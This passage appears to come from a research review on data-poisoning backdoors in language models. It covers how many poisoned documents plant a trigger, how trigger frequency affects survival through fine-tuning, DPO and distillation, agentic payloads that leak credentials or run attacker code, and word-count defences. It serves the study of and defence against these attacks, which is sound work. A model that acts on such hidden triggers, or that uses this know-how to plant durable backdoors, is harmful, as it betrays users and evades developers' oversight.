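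Models of different sizes recognise the trigger early. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied all three Gaperon models and compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases that had the same number of tokens in each word. The difference between real and fake triggers appeared within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. Of the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten that mattered most for continuing ordinary French or German text. The models therefore seem to have connected a new phrase to a behaviour they already had, which may be easier than learning a new behaviour.

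These findings show that a model can combine tokens into a trigger, but not that every model will do so for every phrase. GENERator had to learn to carry information about ACGCCT to the position of ATATAT. Ordinary DNA may provide little training signal for this, because the token that usually follows ATATAT is the same whatever came before it.

### Changing the frequency of one token

The DNA triggers differ in length, meaning and payload as well as in token frequency. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) compares triggers that differ in only one word. The researchers fine-tuned three models that write short descriptions of Java code. Each trigger was a line of code that never runs. They tried 96 words in that line, each found in 0.1% to 1% of the training examples, and poisoned 0.1% of the examples each time.

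Triggers with rarer words worked slightly better. The correlation between a word's frequency and the attack success rate was −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART, so frequency accounted for about 5%, 1% and 16% of the variation in success. The result for CodeT5+ was not statistically significant, probably because every trigger worked at least 88% of the time in that model. Six symbols that never occurred in the training data beat the average success rate in 17 of 18 tests.

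The fixed part of the trigger ended in punctuation that is very common in Java, and the backdoors still worked. However, these models read the whole program before they write the description, so the trigger's last token doesn't have the special position it has when the payload immediately follows the trigger.

Length had a larger effect in some cases. The researchers added between one and ten words of similar frequency to the line of code. With 0.05% of the examples poisoned, the average success rate in CodeT5+ was 2.4% for triggers with one to five added words and 29.6% for those with six to ten. Extra tokens give a model more ways to distinguish the trigger from ordinary text. The TATA trigger may have failed partly because it had only two tokens, so only ACGCCT distinguished it from 31 million ordinary uses of ATATAT.

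## Does a larger clean corpus dilute a trigger?

Extra clean text does little to weaken a backdoor if the text never contains the trigger. In the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Extra clean text would probably weaken the backdoor more if the trigger were a common word, because a larger corpus also contains more ordinary uses of that word, but those experiments didn't test a common word as a trigger.

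### The same 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, and the two smaller sizes also on half and on twice that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they repeated every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

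Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50, which corresponds to visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the average increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack always failed.

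A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so the total was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

This is 0.00016% of the largest corpus. The documents are longer than the recipe suggests, probably because the random tokens came from an OpenAI tokeniser and the models' own tokeniser split them into smaller pieces. The last column of the table gives rough estimates based on Anthropic's published graphs.

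| Parameters | Tokens in corpus | Poisoned share | Tokens per poisoned document | Poisoned documents seen before the backdoor appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million | 190 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million | 110 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million | 140–150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion | 140–150 |

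The largest model read about a billion tokens between one poisoned document and the next, and still learned the backdoor.

This comparison changes the model and the corpus together. Larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions, so their faster learning could hide some dilution. The runs with half and twice the usual data avoid this problem. At each of the two model sizes, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of corpus size. However, the largest of these corpora was only four times the size of the smallest.

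The minimum could be well below 250 documents, because the researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250. In the runs with 500 documents, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 of them, so the runs with 100 documents may have only just failed.

### Switching from English to German

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a payload that requires coherent text. They continued training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. In each poisoned example, the 300 tokens after the trigger were a German translation of the original English. The poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

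The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference. Versions of the model from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 all reached a high success rate after four batches of only poisoned examples.

When the poisoned share of each 1,024-example batch rose from 10% to 50%, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, but they didn't test this separately. The Adam optimizer could explain the result, because the size of its updates depends only weakly on the size of the gradient. A batch with 512 poisoned examples may therefore move the weights only a little further than one with 102. This effect should hardly matter when an attacker has 250 documents in a huge corpus, since few batches would contain more than one of them.

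### Dilution during fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments test a wider range of dataset sizes with the model held fixed. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples that the attack needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count:

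ASR = 0.86·n^(−0.86^β)

Solving for the poison count gives

β = ln(ln n / ln(0.86/ASR)) / ln(1/0.86)

In the formula, the dataset size appears only inside two logarithms. For a 50% success rate, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 20 in a dataset of 100,000.

Souly and colleagues fitted a similar formula to experiments in which GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German. It predicts a success rate of 80% with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the runs needed between 50 and 90. The formulas are therefore more reliable as evidence that dataset size matters little than as predictions of the exact number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas could fit the same data.

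The Llama experiment shows that adding unrelated clean examples doesn't dilute the backdoor much. Every dataset contained as many refused harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned examples, and the researchers added only harmless instructions to make the datasets larger. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if they had added 100,000 more refused harmful requests without the trigger.

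### Clean data before and after the poison

Clean data can matter more when it isn't mixed evenly with the poison. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. They had no good explanation for this, and it contrasts with the Pythia result, where earlier clean training made no difference.

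Clean training after the poison weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In Llama, it fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Training directly against the payload worked much faster. After 100 examples of German questions with English answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to German on fewer than 30% of triggered inputs.

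Some of this weakening presumably also happens between poisoned documents in an evenly mixed corpus, but in the pretraining experiments it was evidently too slow to stop the backdoor from forming.

### Natural uses in a growing corpus

The trigger in the pretraining experiments was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. The language-switching and Llama experiments used three Latin-looking words, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". Souly and colleagues don't report the background frequency of either trigger. Both are probably very rare as complete strings, although "sudo" in lower case is a common Unix command.

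Clean text without the trigger doesn't compete with the payload directly, though it can still weaken the backdoor by changing weights that the backdoor uses. For a common word, direct competition grows with the corpus. Suppose the word occurs naturally f times per token, the clean corpus contains D tokens, and N poisoned documents each contain the word once. The payload then follows this share of its occurrences:

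N/(N + fD)

For 250 poisoned documents, the shares are as follows.

| Natural frequency of the trigger | Corpus of 6 billion tokens | Corpus of 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% |
| Once per billion tokens | 98% | 49% |
| Once per million tokens | 4% | 0.1% |

To keep the share constant as the corpus grows, the attacker must increase N in proportion to D. The attack then needs a constant poisoning rate rather than a constant poison count.

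This inference comes from a simple model that ignores the words around the trigger. Real models also use context, so the attacker may need fewer extra documents than the simple model predicts. In the translation experiment by Xu, Wang and colleagues, even 16 natural uses of a trigger made the attack harder, which supports the general direction of the inference.

However, that experiment didn't vary the size of the clean corpus while holding the trigger's natural frequency constant. A direct test would plant two triggers, a string absent from the clean text and a common word, in corpora of several sizes, then compare how much poison each trigger needs.

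The poisoning rate does affect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on clean text mixed with more poison than a typical backdoor attack uses. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoning rate. If this law also holds at very low rates, a fixed number of poisoned documents would reduce a given model's general quality less as its corpus grows. The backdoor could remain just as strong, and the developer would be less likely to notice a drop in quality.

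### A higher threshold for a tool-using agent

A more complex payload needed many more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to carry out software tasks by running commands. When the date in the model's instructions was in 2026, the backdoored model also ran a command that sent the user's credentials to an outside server. The clean examples were the same kind of conversation with dates from earlier years.

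Across 161 runs, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if its success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when nearly half the training data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the poison count matters and the poisoning rate doesn't. Their evidence for the second part is weak. They report no steady trend with the rate, but the share of successful runs generally rises with it:

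| Poisoned share of the data | Runs with an installed backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

The only dip is small and could easily be due to chance. The poison count and the poisoning rate also tended to rise together, because the researchers varied the poison count by a factor of 127 but the clean count by only a factor of four. The failures at high poisoning rates show that a high rate isn't enough when the poison count is low, but they don't rule out an effect from a much larger clean dataset.

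Near the threshold, the random seed could determine the outcome. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples had almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The clean examples had a clearer effect on behavior without the trigger. The table covers only the runs in which the backdoor was installed. A backdoor counts as hidden if the payload appeared on at most 2% of untriggered prompts.

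| Clean examples | Installed backdoors | Hidden backdoors | Median rate of payload without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often learned to run the extra command regardless of the date. The clean conversations taught it to run the command only in 2026, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

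### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Sometimes a model learns a backdoor only because of the clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and asked it to write lists of numbers. They fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. Every prompt included the name "Michael", which served as the trigger.

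After this training, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, it answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the extra training can't explain the result.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists alone don't allow the model to separate the name from the number task, because the two always occur together. Clean lists without the name resolve the ambiguity. They illustrate this with a regression model in which the strength of the backdoor is

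L = 1/(1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the training method's resistance to learning from the task and from the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and L = 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. Unrelated clean examples have q = 0, so they leave L at 0.03. This fits another of the paper's results, in which the model gave no German answers when general instructions replaced all the clean lists.

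Even closely matched clean data diluted the backdoor when there was very little poison. With 500 poisoned lists, the rate of German peaked at 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, but at 0% and 2% with 200,000. Clarke and colleagues point out that with 200,000 clean lists, a batch of 128 contained less than one poisoned list on average. That can't be the whole explanation, because 1,500 poisoned lists among 400,000 clean ones still produced peak rates of 42% to 62%, even though only about one poisoned list appeared in every two batches.

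### Why 250 isn't a universal number

The thresholds in these experiments differ widely, partly because some models were trained on the same poisoned examples several times. Clarke and colleagues found that training once on 50,000 different poisoned lists had a similar effect to training ten times on 5,000. The table therefore also gives the total number of presentations (the poison count multiplied by the number of passes through the data).

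| Experiment | Payload | Poison count needed | Presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German | 50–90 | 50–90 |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Clarke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | German, learned from number lists | About 500 | About 5,000 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Hidden command | At least 750 | At least 1,500 |

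The definitions of success also differ. Pallakonda and colleagues required a success rate of 90%, while in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, 500 lists led the model to answer only 18% of triggered prompts in German at the end of training.

The payload probably explains much of the remaining difference. Each gibberish document gives the model hundreds of random tokens to learn from, whereas the number lists contain no direct example of the German answers. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant count of poisoned documents holds for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005% in single runs, and the triggers worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training.

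The poisoning rate may also matter more for other kinds of learning. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt changes in how well models learn facts as the share of relevant data in a mixture varies. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Rando and Tramèr on training from human preferences, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data did not produce a backdoor that worked on all harmful requests.

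The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings, even for one model and one payload. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16, the number needed for an 80% success rate fell from 90 to 20. Making the clean dataset 100 times bigger changed the number less.

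## Do rare triggers survive later training?

A rare trigger often survives later training because that training contains few or no examples that contradict the payload. But clean training also changes weights that the model uses for all text, and Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor in Pythia. Rarity can also keep a backdoor from passing to a new model trained to imitate the backdoored one, because the new model can't learn a response to words it never sees.

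### Why fine-tuning may leave a rare word alone

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, considered an attacker who publishes a backdoored copy of BERT, which a user then downloads and fine-tunes on clean data for a task such as spam detection. Kurita et al. expected this fine-tuning to overwrite the backdoor if the trigger was a common word, so they used rare strings such as "cf" and "bb". A word's input embedding gets no gradient from texts without the word, so fine-tuning should hardly change the embeddings of these strings.

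Kurita and colleagues also worked out how the first step of fine-tuning affects the backdoor. Let L_P be the loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the backdoor works, and let L_F be the loss on the user's clean data. With gradient descent at a learning rate of η, the step changes L_P by approximately

−η·(∇L_P · ∇L_F)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the clean text doesn't contain the trigger, ∇L_F is zero for every weight in the trigger's input row, so that row adds nothing to the sum. The other weights can still contribute. Where the two gradients point in opposite directions, clean training raises L_P and weakens the backdoor.

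The researchers therefore penalised opposing gradients when they planted the backdoor. They also gave the trigger an embedding that BERT would easily associate with the target label. After clean fine-tuning, they inserted the trigger into inputs with other labels and measured the label flip rate, the share that the model assigned to the target label. The rate was 100% on film-review sentences, even when they had planted the backdoor using a different set of reviews. It was 97% to 100% for offensive language but about 60% for spam, perhaps because spam emails contain many other signs of spam.

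The triggers were equally rare in all these runs, but their survival depended on the user's training settings. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the flip rate on film reviews from 100% to 65%. If the triggers were absent from the reviews, their embeddings had zero gradient and the higher learning rate couldn't have moved them, so changes to other weights must have weakened the backdoor.

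A trigger only has to be rare in the fine-tuning data, not in the language as a whole. When Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, the flip rate on film reviews was again 100%. People often write about these companies, but presumably not in film reviews. But the experiments didn't use common words such as "the" as triggers, so they didn't test the claim that fine-tuning would overwrite a common trigger.

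### Common words can survive too

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) did test common words in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*. They trained BERT to produce a fixed internal output whenever a text contained the trigger, without choosing a task or a target label. A classifier that a user later builds on this output tends to give all triggered texts the same label. To measure how well a trigger survived clean fine-tuning, they counted the copies they had to insert into a text to change its label. Short, rare strings required an average of 1.0 to 1.5 copies on seven datasets of reviews and abusive language, and 5 to 6 on two spam datasets.

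They then picked nine words of different frequencies from 8,000 Amazon reviews, planted all nine as triggers in one model and fine-tuned it on those reviews. In a second model, they planted six words that express an opinion and three neutral ones. The table gives some of the results.

| Word | Model | Occurrences in the reviews | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | First | 40,124 | 1.7 |
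| "that" | First | 8,055 | 4.3 |
| "one" | First | 3,959 | 4.1 |
| "way" | First | 1,022 | 2.5 |
| "useful" | First | 128 | 3.5 |
| "great" | Second | 2,886 | 8.4 |
| "best" | Second | 1,215 | 3.2 |
| "bad" | Second | 931 | 14.8 |
| "disappointed" | Second | 492 | 2.6 |

Frequency made little difference in the first model. Rarer words needed slightly more insertions, but the rank correlation between rarity and the number of insertions was only about 0.2. In another model, nine unusual words such as "solipsism" and "serendipity" needed 2.4 insertions on average, compared with 3.0 for the other nine words. This advantage for rare words is small given how much individual words differ.

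The figure of 1.7 insertions for "the" is misleading, because an average review already contained about five copies of the word, while most reviews contained no copies of "useful". Shen and colleagues found that the backdoor responded only when a text contained enough copies of "the", so the natural copies counted too.

In the second model, fine-tuning did weaken some common trigger words. "Bad" needed about 15 insertions, while "one", which occurs four times as often, needed only about four in either model. This is probably because "bad" occurs mostly in negative reviews, so its natural uses all push the model in the same direction, whereas "one" occurs in both kinds of review and its gradients largely cancel out. Frequency also mattered among the opinion words, with "great" losing more of its effect than "love", and "love" more than "best". A high background frequency therefore seems to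 endanger a backdoor mainly when the word's natural uses help the model with its new task.

These backdoors also survived for a different reason from the one Kurita and colleagues gave. Shen and colleagues combined the embedding table of a backdoored model with the other layers of a clean one, and vice versa. Whether the combined model produced the planted output depended almost entirely on whether those other layers were backdoored. Those layers receive gradients from every clean text, whether or not it contains the trigger.

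Fine-tuning on enough clean data removed the backdoors. Most triggers kept working until the fine-tuning set reached 128,000 reviews, when some, including "serendipity", had largely stopped working. At 512,000 reviews, the attack no longer worked. Training for 25 passes over a small dataset weakened the backdoors much less.

Training on a larger dataset changes the shared layers more, but a larger dataset is also more likely to contain the trigger. At roughly 100 words per review, a word that occurs once per million words would appear, on average, less than once in a dataset of 8,000 reviews and about 50 times in one of 512,000. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

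### From pretraining to a finished chatbot

After pretraining, chatbot developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Many then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. A backdoor that produced gibberish still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts after both later stages. It also survived when they poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens, or about a million. A second backdoor, which made the model repeat its prompt, survived as well.

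A third backdoor was meant to make the models answer harmful requests, but it had no measurable effect on safety in the finished chatbots. The models had never learned to give coherent answers to such requests, so Zhang and colleagues don't attribute this result to the safety training.

Their fourth attack, which used no trigger, made models favour one product over another or a false claim over a true one, and it survived too. Because this attack involved ordinary names, such as printer brands, poisoned associations evidently don't need a rare string to persist. The experiments didn't vary the frequency of a trigger, so they can't show whether a rare one persists better.

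Other clean training has disabled backdoors completely or almost completely. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning that worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts until clean DPO deactivated it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of simple backdoors to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another.

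Later training that contains the trigger and happens to reward the payload can also strengthen a backdoor, as clean reinforcement learning did in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*.

### An agent with an ordinary trigger and a rare one

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares an ordinary-looking trigger with a rare one. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They then trained each model to act as an agent that writes computer commands, using clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The payload was a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server.

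The rare trigger was a fixed string of ten unusual punctuation marks. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic". The researchers tested the finished agents on about 1,000 prompts with each trigger, running each prompt 32 times. The table gives averages over three training runs, using the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents.

| Parameters | Rare trigger, payload in at least one of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, at least one of 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt | Ordinary trigger, single attempt |
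|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 50.9% |

Both backdoors worked better in larger models, and the ordinary trigger was much more effective at every size. Results varied a lot between training runs, but the ranges for the 4-billion-parameter model don't overlap (4% to 20% for the rare trigger and 88% to 97% for the ordinary one).

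These figures combine how well the model learned the backdoor with how well the backdoor survived. Comparing the success rates after supervised fine-tuning with those at the end isolates survival. In the largest model, the rare trigger's rate fell from 13.1% to 10.5%, while the ordinary trigger's stayed at about 92%. In the two smaller models, the rare trigger also lost a larger share of its effect than the ordinary one. With only three runs per setting, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that rarity protected the backdoor.

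The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, because the two triggers also appeared in different kinds of prompt. The ordinary trigger was part of the user's request for the agent to set something up, and downloading and running a program is a natural response to such a request. The rare string appeared in a scrap of text, such as a log entry or chat message, attached to an unrelated task like checking files. The researchers had removed all requests to download or install something from these tasks, because such requests might have set off the payload without the trigger.

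The results for the rare trigger also suggest that the task mattered. The payload appeared in 1.8% of attempts. If every attempt had been equally likely to produce it, roughly 40% of prompts would have had at least one success. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts. Moving the rare string to a random place in the task raised the share of prompts with a success only to 12.5%, so its position was probably not the problem.

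Some of the 92.7% for the ordinary trigger may be a response to the type of request rather than to the file path. The researchers checked that poisoned models almost never produced the payload in other command-line tasks without a trigger, but they don't report a test on setup requests with different paths.

The "ordinary" paths were all invented, so each exact path may have had a background frequency of zero, just like the rare string, although its parts were more familiar. The backdoor worked equally well with paths that weren't in the poisoned documents, because the model had learned a pattern that covers a family of strings. A better-controlled experiment would put both triggers into the same requests and vary only how often each occurs in the clean training data.

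The way the poisoned documents presented the link between trigger and payload mattered at least as much as the choice of trigger. With the less effective presentation, the largest model produced the payload on 3.2% of prompts containing the ordinary trigger and 0.0% of those containing the rare one.

The researchers tested lower poisoning rates only with the rare trigger. In the largest model, the trigger worked on 20.0% of prompts in a comparable run with a 0.1% poisoning rate, but hardly ever at 0.01% or 0.0005%.

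### Copying a backdoored model

Many developers make small models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The student can train on text the teacher wrote. It can also learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which provides much more information about the teacher.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student model trained to match its teacher's probabilities on harmless text inherits the teacher's backdoor. The teachers were six Llama 2 models from earlier research, with backdoor triggers that made them answer harmful requests. Each was distilled into a clean model using Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The trigger words occurred in at most about 1% of the instructions. All six students answered fewer than 6% of triggered harmful requests. Five of the teachers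 had fairly weak backdoors, with success rates of 10% to 37%. The sixth is the most convincing case, because the success rate fell from 93% in the teacher to 2% in the student.

De Muri and colleagues then planted new backdoors whose triggers combined three words that are each common in the distillation data. In the Alpaca data, "following", "given" and "sentence" each appear about 3,800 to 5,400 times, but together only 128 times. The backdoor therefore rarely activated during distillation, yet the student answered 24% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 2% without it. When the backdoor was meant to make the model answer in French, it succeeded 63% of the time in the student.

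This happens because a single trigger word already makes the payload slightly more probable in the teacher. Suppose that "given" raises the probability of the payload's first token from one in a million to one in a thousand. If the teacher answers 5,000 prompts containing that word, only about five answers will begin with that token. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learns from the raised probability on all 5,000 prompts.

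To test this, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca example that contained a trigger word, then put the examples back in stages. The more of these examples the student was trained on, the better the backdoor transferred. Most of the effect came from examples with just one of the three trigger words, which were by far the most numerous. Putting examples back also made the dataset larger, but that probably matters less, since doubling the number of passes through the full dataset raised the French backdoor's success rate only from 58% to 64%.

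They also compared six ways of choosing the words, one of which used only words that never occurred in the distillation data. More frequent words generally led to more transfer, particularly for the French payload. No method was best on every dataset. Words from a mathematics dataset transferred poorly when the student trained on other kinds of text, as we would expect if transfer depends on how often the words appear in the student's own data.

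The results for harmful requests call for some caution because distillation can weaken a student's safety training in general. A Qwen2.5 student answered 63% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it. The trigger made no difference in a Mistral student. The French payload provides better evidence because students almost never answered in French without the trigger.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a backdoor that made the model refuse to answer. Of the four triggers, the one made of frequent words transferred best. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each student refused. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of these prompts, and the students refused at most 1.5% before distillation.

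| Student | Trained on the teacher's written answers | Matched the teacher's probabilities on the same kind of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Students therefore needed access to the teacher's probabilities as well as frequent trigger words, because the written answers contained hardly any trace of the payload. When students matched probabilities on lists of numbers instead of ordinary instructions, they refused only 2% to 9% of triggered prompts.

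### When absence protects a backdoor and when it blocks one

Fine-tuning and distillation start from opposite positions. A fine-tuned model begins with the backdoor, whereas a student usually begins without it. A simple model makes the consequence clear. Let s be the strength of the association between trigger and payload, from 0 to 1, with a starting value of s₀. Suppose that each training example containing a trigger word moves s by a fraction a of its distance from s*, the value that the training data favour. After n such examples, the strength is

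s = s* + (s₀ − s*)·(1 − a)ⁿ

For clean fine-tuning of a backdoored model, s₀ is 1, and s* is 0 if the clean examples contradict the payload. For a clean student that learns to match a backdoored teacher's probabilities, s₀ is 0 and s* is 1 in the ideal case. The strengths below use an illustrative a of 0.001.

| Examples with a trigger word | Backdoored model after clean fine-tuning | Clean student after distillation |
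|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

If the trigger words never occur in the later training data, the fine-tuned model keeps the backdoor it started with, and the student, which started without the backdoor, doesn't learn it.

The value of s* explains some of the exceptions. Reviews that contain "one" don't favour either label, so they hardly contradict a backdoor triggered by that word, and s* stays close to 1. Reinforcement learning that rewards the payload also has a high s*. A student model that trains only on written answers has an s* near 0, because the payload almost never appears in them.

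The simple model leaves out the weights that all words share. Changes to these weights can weaken a backdoor even when n is 0, which is probably what happened when Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate. The protection a rare trigger gets therefore depends on how much later training changes the rest of the network.

A developer who distrusts a downloaded model can train a clean model on its written answers instead of fine-tuning the downloaded model directly. This looks safer, at least against triggers that are absent from the prompts, but it may still pass on some of what the downloaded model, or teacher, has learned. Mansurov and colleagues found that teachers trained on the questions of a science test passed on part of their advantage through written answers, and even through lists of numbers.

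## Can word counts reveal a trigger in the training data?

Word counts can reveal a trigger in labelled data, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, because the trigger occurs with one label far more often than expected by chance. But many harmless words also occur more often with one label. The more reliable methods therefore use counts only to shortlist words, then test how each one affects a trained model. Pretraining text has no labels, so most of these methods don't apply to it directly.

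### How to score a word

The simplest score is label purity, which Li and colleagues use in *BFClass*. It is the share of a word's documents that have the most common label among them:

label purity(w) = (documents that contain w and have its most common label) / (all documents that contain w)

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, use a log-likelihood ratio. It compares a word's frequency in texts with the suspected target label t with its frequency in all other texts:

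LLR(w) = ln(P(w | t) / P(w | not t))

P(w | t) is the number of times w occurs in texts with label t, divided by the total number of words in those texts.

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, use a z-score, which also takes into account how many documents contain the word:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of documents that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with the target label, and p₀ is the share of all documents with that label. The denominator is the standard deviation of p̂, which is roughly how far p̂ would differ from p₀ by chance if the word were unrelated to the label.

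With two equally common labels, p₀ is 0.5. If a of the word's documents have the target label and b have the other, the formula simplifies to

z = (a − b)/√n

The highest possible score is therefore √n, so a word in very few documents can't get a high z-score.

The table applies all three scores to a balanced set of 42,500 film reviews. The rare trigger has no natural uses, and the common trigger occurs naturally in 10% of the reviews, evenly split between the labels. Each has the minimum amount of poison from the line that Li and colleagues fitted, which is 64 reviews for the rare word and 455 for the common one. The honest word is an ordinary expression of opinion in 5,000 reviews, 60% of them positive. (The LLR column assumes that both labels have equally many words and puts a one in place of the zero count.)

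| Word | Reviews with target label | Reviews with other label | Label purity | LLR | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger | 64 | 0 | 100% | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Common trigger | 2,580 | 2,125 | 55% | 0.19 | 6.6 |
| Honest word | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60% | 0.41 | 14.1 |

Label purity distinguishes the rare trigger from the other two words, but any word that occurs in only one review also has a purity of 100%. Such a word has a z-score of only 1, which separates it from the rare trigger. However, the honest word has a higher z-score than either trigger. A score of 14 rules out chance as the reason for the uneven split, but it can't show whether an attacker or ordinary usage caused it.

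The example keeps p₀ at 0.5 for simplicity. Adding 455 positive reviews would raise p₀ to 0.505 and lower the common trigger's z-score to 5.9.

### Discarding the outliers

He and colleagues calculated z-scores for the words in four datasets. They flagged every word whose score was at least 18 standard deviations from the average, then discarded all training examples that contained a flagged word and had the label associated with it. This method needs no trained model and no clean data for comparison.

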